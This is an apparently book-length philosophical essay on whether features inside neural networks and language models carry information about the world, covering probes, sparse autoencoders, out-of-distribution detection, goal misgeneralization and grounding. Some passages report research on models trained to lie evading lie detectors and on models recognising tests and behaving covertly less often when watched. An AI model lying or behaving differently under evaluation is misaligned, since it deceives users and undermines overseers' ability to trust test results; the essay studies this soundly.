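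In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to ensure that models' false answers were real lies. He used 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked their beliefs in the reasoning they wrote before answering. When a prompt simply told the model to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models of very different sizes. On the 13 trained liars, every detector that relied on activations or on the probabilities of the model's answers did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over lies and honest answers. That figure is partly an artefact, because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models also perform poorly on long texts and conversations of several turns.

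### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations from a small number of features at a time. They hope each feature will correspond to one concept and so be more stable than what a probe finds. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on eight datasets, with changes such as switching the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Classifiers built on autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary probes on the changed examples.

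*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from a given text. A few worked well on new data, but the standard way of choosing features, by their performance on the original data, could easily miss them. It would therefore be hasty to conclude that the language models' own features changed.

The autoencoder can also misread activations when the variables behind them have not changed. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows this with artificial activations generated from three known variables. The autoencoders' training cases had the first and second variables active together, or the second and third. The autoencoders could not reconstruct cases with the first and third active together, even though the activations were still generated from the same variables. Sparse coding, a method that runs a new search for a small set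 of variables to explain each case, recovered all three. So if an autoencoder feature stops activating on a new input, we can't infer that the network has stopped representing something.

Results with images are more encouraging. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers based on autoencoder features did better on images from a shifted distribution than those based on the original activations.

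### Do networks register that an input is unfamiliar?

To track a domain, as the fox does at the stream, a network would need a signal that it had crossed a boundary. An obvious candidate is the probability that a generative model, which learns to produce examples like its training data, assigns to a new input. A low probability presumably means the input is unfamiliar.

Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that using a model's likelihoods to detect unfamiliar images can fail badly. They trained models on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles and tested them on SVHN's photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than images like those they had been trained on. The likelihoods seemed to depend on simple pixel statistics rather than on what the pictures showed. *Input complexity and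 out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods whatever they depict, and that correcting for complexity gives a much better detector.

An unfamiliar case can be more probable than a familiar one. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time and you toss it 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. But so many sequences have roughly 600 heads that you will practically always get one of those, and 1,000 heads in a row would make you suspect a different coin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested whether the likelihoods of new inputs were *typical* of the training data, rather than whether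 they were high. This test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases that had caused trouble.

Many other methods use a classifier's uncertainty, or the distance between a new input's activations and those of the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that neither uncertainty nor distance is the same as unfamiliarity. For example, the network for fox and lynx prints may be uncertain about a half-melted fox print, although its training photographs included many half-melted prints. A dog's print is new to it, but the claw unit fires and the network confidently classifies it as a fox print. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data don't remove such errors, and that generative models have their own limitations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026)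 proposes using autoencoder features instead, which might show a person what is unusual about an input, but it still treats the task as deciding whether the input came from the training distribution.

Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agents called for help whenever they were unsure which move to make. They rarely called when they met a coin in the middle of a level, although this had never happened in training. Most of their calls came at the far right wall, after they had passed the coin. In training, a level had always ended there, so the agents had presumably never learned what to do next. Calling for help at random moments worked significantly better than calling when unsure.

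A change in the input can also affect a language model's features without showing up in its token probabilities. Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens it reads. Translation into French or Spanish didn't measurably raise perplexity but made true and false statements harder to separate, so monitoring perplexity alone would not have detected the problem.

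Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be enough to track a domain. It would miss a photograph of a pheasant's track that looked just like a quail's, and it would flag photographs of quail tracks in red mud, although quail had made them as usual. A detector can at best establish that the inputs have changed, and judging whether the change matters requires knowing why the correlation held.

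Some language models seem to distinguish tests from other situations. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested. The models also behaved covertly less often when they were aware of a test. This is a little like the fox's change of behaviour at the stream. It also means that good behaviour in a test may be a poor sign of good behaviour elsewhere.

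### Behaviour and interventions

We often can't tell from a network's behaviour what its features represent, because different features can produce the same behaviour. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that looks for the coin, one that looks for the wall and one that runs to the right will follow much the same path. Moving the coin rules out the first, and the wall that agents can walk through rules out the second, but each test excludes only the alternatives that someone has thought of.

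Some of these alternatives are hard to think of. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that some agents in this kind of maze seemed to prefer shape. It traced this preference to the colour channel (red, green or blue) that an agent happened to use to detect its goal. An agent that seemed to have learned about lines may therefore have been responding to a colour.

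*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests whether an agent intends an outcome by checking whether it would behave differently if that outcome were guaranteed. The usual CoinRun agent carries on to the end of the level even when it is guaranteed the coin, so it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places does change course. The test identifies the outcome that explains the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't identify any feature that represents that outcome.

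Researchers can change a feature directly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied an agent that looks for cheese and identified 11 channels in its network that seem to track where the cheese is. The researchers wrote a positive value into these channels at another square of the maze, without moving the cheese, and the agent became more likely to head for that square. A score for how probable the path to the chosen square was, averaged over all the squares in 13 by 13 mazes, was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the agent probably has other ways of finding cheese that the researchers missed.

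A probe could have shown that these channels carry information about the cheese. The intervention shows that the rest of the network also uses them to choose a path, so they have a consumer, as Millikan's theory requires. But a network can carry information without using it. Ying and colleagues found that pushing a model's activations along truth directions specific to one kind of statement made it more confident of correct answers, while pushing them along the general truth direction made its answers slightly worse. The general direction works better for a probe, but the model may not use it to decide what to say. If nothing in the model uses it, it has no content on Millikan's view.

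An intervention can't determine content by itself either. When the researchers activated a cheese channel at an empty square, they may have made the network falsely represent cheese there. Or the channel may mean only *go here*, which is an instruction and can't be false. The agent goes to the square in both cases. Training an agent to approach cheese when a light is green and avoid it when the light is red could help separate the two readings. If the same channel marked the cheese under both lights, and activating it at a square drew the agent there under green but drove it away under red, the channel could not mean *go here*. It could still represent some other object instead of cheese, if that object had always accompanied the cheese in training.

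## Which domains do the signs inside a text-trained model belong to?

The maze agent received an image of the cheese, but a language model trained on text alone receives only sentences that people have written about bats or mayors. If one of its features carries natural information about bats, that information must have come through those sentences, so it is limited to what sentences can carry.

### Sentences as natural signs

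Millikan counts true sentences spoken in the normal way as natural signs. According to Bar-On, Millikan's 2017 account makes it the function of descriptive language to supply natural information to hearers. People keep saying "it's raining" because hearers can act on it, and hearers would stop acting on it if the words rarely went with rain. So the correlation and the usefulness of the words sustain each other. This requires only that people tell the truth often enough to make listening worthwhile. If someone says "it's raining" under a blue sky to keep a friend indoors, his sentence is false but keeps its usual content, because he copied it from people who used it to report rain.

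A word is a conventional sign, meaning that people pass on its use by copying and that a different sound would have worked just as well. According to *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs*, reading such a sign mainly consists of tracking its domain, the family of uses from which the speaker copied it. A zoologist who writes "bat" has copied people who used the word for an animal, and a cricketer has copied people who used it for a piece of wood. Bar-On's notes give the example of "Hit me!", which asks for a card at a blackjack table and for a blow elsewhere. The two expressions look alike, as quail and pheasant tracks do, but no physical boundary such as a stream separates their domains. Cricketers in Lahore and Leeds copy from the same family of uses, while one household may use "bat" in both ways.

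The speaker's thoughts don't determine which family a sign belongs to. If you use the name "Bill" that you copied from people talking about Bill Brown, you are saying something about Brown, even if you are thinking of Bill Green.

### From an activation to a bat

Suppose a zoologist watches bats catch moths in a darkened room and correctly writes, "Bats can hunt in the dark." Many other people have written that bats are blind, though bats can see. Suppose a language model trains on both claims, and one of its features comes to fire on the first and another on the second. Three links connect each activation with bats.

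| Link | What sustains it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and words | The trained weights | Further training, or text too unlike the training text |
| Words and the writer's belief | Writers copy common usage and mostly write what they think | Fiction, jokes, lies, and text that no person wrote |
| Belief and fact | Writers look for themselves or learn from people who did | Hearsay that nobody checked, and facts that have since changed |

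All three links hold for the zoologist's report. If natural signs form chains, as Millikan says, the first activation carries the information that bats can hunt in the dark, and its domain is wherever all three reasons hold at once. For the claim that bats are blind, the first two links hold but the last fails, so the second activation carries the information that the writer believes bats are blind, but not that bats are blind.

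The rumour survives because people hear it from one another and the phrase "blind as a bat" keeps it familiar. The words and the belief therefore go together for a reason, but that reason would hold whatever bats' eyes were like. The zoologist, by contrast, would have written something else if the bats had flown into the walls.

Repetition makes this difference hard to detect. Suppose naturalists are right nine times in ten about what an animal can sense, and we start with even odds on some claim. One naturalist's report raises the odds to 9:1, and three independent reports raise them to 729:1. If a thousand people repeat what one naturalist said, the odds are still 9:1, just as twenty prints from one bird are little better evidence of its species than one print. But the training program adjusts the weights a thousand times for the repetitions and only three times for the independent reports.

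The usual training for predicting the next word weighs true and false statements only by how often they occur. If "blind" follows "Bats are" in 30% of the texts where those words occur, and nothing else in the context helps, the model makes the smallest average error by giving "blind" a probability of 0.3, whether or not bats are blind. Widely believed falsehoods would also be a useful test for truth probes, because on most ordinary facts a probe that detects what people commonly assert will look like one that detects truth.

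### Does an octopus learn about rain?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue for something close to the view that a text-trained model's features are only ever about text. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, which concern something outside language. A system trained only on form, such as the marks on a page, receives no examples of that relation, so they conclude that it can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

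They illustrate this with two castaways, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable and learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in similar exchanges. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has never connected any word with a stick.

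The story has proved a poor forecast of what models would fail to do. Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear question on GPT-2, an early language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" But in 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem* pointed out that models often gave plausible answers to questions about things like coconut catapults. The argument about meaning doesn't depend on the forecast, though. Even if A never noticed the substitution, one could still doubt that the octopus's messages meant anything beyond what she read into them.

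Natural information requires less than meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. They accept that whatever the octopus learns reflects the castaways' intents. Suppose that castaway A usually reports rain when it rains on her island, and that these reports produce a certain state in the octopus. The state correlates with rain on the island as long as A reports the weather honestly and the cable works. On Millikan's 2004 account, the state seems to be a natural sign of rain when A's report is true.

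Her 2017 account makes this less clear because it requires a sign's user to be able to collect enough examples of the correlation. The octopus never encounters rain, so it can learn only how messages go with other messages. A person who could read the octopus's state would learn that A was getting wet. So the same state might carry information about rain for this person but only about messages for the octopus. Similarly, those who say that a language model's features carry information only about text may have a different user in mind from those who say that the features carry information about the world.

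But people learn about many things they never encounter, and Millikan allows for indirect signs. Someone who has read about volcanoes can learn from a newspaper that one has erupted. That reader has at least seen fires and mountains, while the octopus has no experience of anything on land. It is hard to say how much of this background an indirect sign requires.

Bender and Koller's emphasis on intentions is a separate disagreement with Millikan. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* similarly argues that many expressions have several possible interpretations, that selecting one requires a speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the necessary attitudes. For Millikan, the history of copying can select the interpretation. If a model produces "bat" after a paragraph about wickets, it does so because of how cricketers used the word, and that may be enough to make the word mean a piece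 of wood.

But this gives meaning only to the model's words. Nobody handed down the feature that helped produce "bat", so it doesn't inherit a meaning from cricketers as the word does. Whether it represents bats depends on what training selected it to do and on how the rest of the model uses it.

### What human feedback adds

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first circulated in 2023, published in final form in February 2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that some language models represent the world. They require an internal state to stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to what it represents, and to have acquired the function of carrying that information through a history of selection.

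Text can satisfy the first condition, in their view, because the people who write it are in contact with the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our thoughts can still be about it because we learned of it from others whose knowledge goes back to people who handled it. A model trained on text is connected to uranium in the same way, through the people who wrote the text.

Training a model on richer data than text would not give it more direct contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything people see, hear and do from birth. A model trained to continue these recordings would have much more information about the world than a language model. But like a language model, it would learn from people's encounters with things and have none of its own.

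The second condition is harder to meet, because the success of a model that only predicts the next word depends on whether it gets the word right. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a common method, the model produces several answers to a question and people rank them by standards that include truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. This process preserves internal states that help produce true answers, and it does so because those states carry information about the world. They thereby acquire the function of carrying that information, so they can misrepresent.

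Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models that have only learned to predict text. Their best cases are formal ones, such as a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game and develops states that track the position of the pieces. This seems a good case because a complete list of moves determines the position, without depending on a writer's belief that could be wrong.

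Suppose a model's developers ask it whether bats are blind, and the person who ranks its answers wrongly believes they are. She ranks "yes" first, and training strengthens whatever helped to produce that answer. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a reply from 2026, argues that features in a model trained only to predict text represent which words occur together, and that post-training redirects them towards human beliefs. On this view, post-training changes what the features represent without making them represent the world.

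Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a representation can often be wrong, as the alarms of prey animals are. But a monkey gains nothing when a false alarm makes it look up at a cloud, while a model that agrees with a mistaken rater gets its full reward. When the rater is wrong, the model succeeds because of her belief, not because of the state of bats' eyes. The small network for fox and lynx prints had the same problem with rangers' labels. I think the reply is right about rewards that depend only on a person's opinion.

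Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks grounding is something organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this contact but can't create it. On his view, post-training's connection with the world comes from the people who rate the answers. Relying on others doesn't seem to rule out grounding on Millikan's theory, since bees that watch a dance also rely on another bee's visit to the flowers. But those bees then fly out and go hungry if there is no nectar, while a rater who never checks an answer supplies no such consequence when the answer is wrong.

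Other kinds of training do supply it, such as that of the recent models Coelho Mollo and Millière mention, which learn from images, a robot's movements and the results of its actions. If training rewards a robot for actually lifting a cup, the robot gains nothing by matching someone's mistaken belief about where the cup is. The features that guide its arm are then much better candidates for representing cups than features trained on a rater's approval.

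Much of a model's usefulness may not depend on who is right here. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without having representations directed at it. Where zoologists are right about bats, a feature that represented only their beliefs about bats would serve a reader nearly as well as one that represented bats.

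### When the office changes hands

The links in the table can also stop holding after training. Suppose Adams succeeded Clark as mayor of a town in January 2022. A developer trains a model on text up to the end of 2025, and one of its features makes "Adams" more probable when someone asks who the mayor is. Baker takes office in January 2026. In March a resident asks the model who the mayor is, and it outputs "Adams is the mayor."

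A newspaper printed the same sentence in October 2025, and it was true. Bar-On explains that for Millikan the time at which someone says "It's raining" is part of the sign, and stands for the time of the rain. Similarly, the newspaper's sentence signifies that Adams was mayor in October 2025, and it still carries that information. The model's answer in March 2026 is a new sign with a new time, and it is false because the model has used training text from one period to answer a question about another.

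The feature's domain in time ended when Adams left office. Until then, the firing correlated with Adams being mayor because she had won an election and kept the job. The weights and the old newspapers didn't change in January, so neither would show that the domain had ended.

If the feature has a content about the town, it might be *Adams is mayor now* or only *Adams was mayor when the training text ended*. Older documents in the training data help to decide between these. Predicting "Adams" as the current mayor would have been a mistake in text from 2018. If the feature learned to fire only when the context suggested a date from 2022 onwards, its successes depended on Adams being mayor at the time of the text. *Adams is mayor now* is then the better candidate on Millikan's approach, and the firing in March is false.

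The feature is wrong in March even if it is only about text, because journalists are by then writing "Baker". A change of office changes both the facts and what people write, so it is a poor test of whether a feature represents the world or only what people write. The rumour about bats is a better test because what people write in that case differs from the facts.

A model can also give outdated answers about the period its training text covers. Suppose the data contain 1,000 undated sentences that name the current mayor, and 650 of them name Clark because he held the office for longer. If a question gives no clue to the date, the best prediction from these sentences is "Clark", even though he left office four years before the data end. Post-training could correct this by rewarding the most recent name in the data, but it couldn't supply the name of someone who took office after the data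 end.

From the dates and weekdays in its training text, a model could learn a rule for working out the day of the week for any date, including dates in 2030, after the text ends. There is no such rule for working out who is mayor on a given date, because names are signs that a model has to learn individually, so its list of mayors stops where the training text does.

For one town, the domain ends on the day of the handover. A user who asks about many offices will see accuracy decline gradually. If one office in five changes hands each year, at random, 80% of the model's answers will still be right after one year, 64% after two and 51% after three. The user can't tell from these averages which answers have expired, but can use them to judge how much to trust an answer they haven't checked.

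To track this boundary, a model would need today's date, the approximate end date of its training text, and some information about how long mayors usually serve. It could then answer that Adams was mayor at the end of 2025 and may have been replaced. Alternatively, a developer can let the model search for a recent page that names Baker. The answer then depends on a new chain of signs with its own date. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what bears the content in such a system. It might be the original model or the whole arrangement, including the search tool. The old feature could still fire for Adams while the whole system correctly answered "Baker".

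A tester could ask the question without a date, then with today's date, and then with a page that names Baker. This would be more informative than counting wrong answers after a handover, which would mix up several failures. If the date alone produced a warning that the mayor might have changed, the model would be responding to the edge of the domain. If the output was still "Adams" with the page in the input, the old correlation would be outweighing a better sign.

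### One model, many domains

A large model trains on newspapers, novels, jokes and instruction manuals from many different years. No single domain covers all the signs inside it. A feature that indicates whether the subject of a sentence is plural depends only on the first link in the table, so it works in novels as well as in news, provided the grammar is familiar. The feature for Adams stops being a sign of who is mayor when she leaves office, though it may still indicate that a text mentions her. The feature for "bats are blind" can indicate a writer's belief in any year, but there is no domain in which it indicates that bats are blind.

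An average over mixed text depends on the mixture, as it did in the survey of both woods. If "the president has resigned" is true in 90% of the news articles that contain it and in none of the novels, how often it is true overall depends on how many novels the developer collects. A model that can tell news from fiction doesn't have to rely on that average. Signs of fiction, such as dialogue or an invented town, mark the boundary between the two kinds of text, as the stream does between the two woods.

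How finely to divide the text is less clear. Borg worried that nothing stops us from drawing the domain of a sentence as narrowly as we like, and we could also separate sports news from other news, or one newspaper from another. The division should depend on what sustains the correlation. If two newspapers reprint the same agency's reports, a mistake by the agency will mislead readers of both, so the newspapers belong in the same domain for those reports. If one of them later dismisses its fact-checkers and starts writing its own reports, we will need to separate them, even if their pages look the same.

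The mixture now also includes text generated by models. If someone posts the model's March 2026 answer on a website, a later model may train on "Adams is the mayor" as a sentence from that month. No writer went to the town hall or even formed a belief about who worked there, but the sentence looks just like a report from someone who did.
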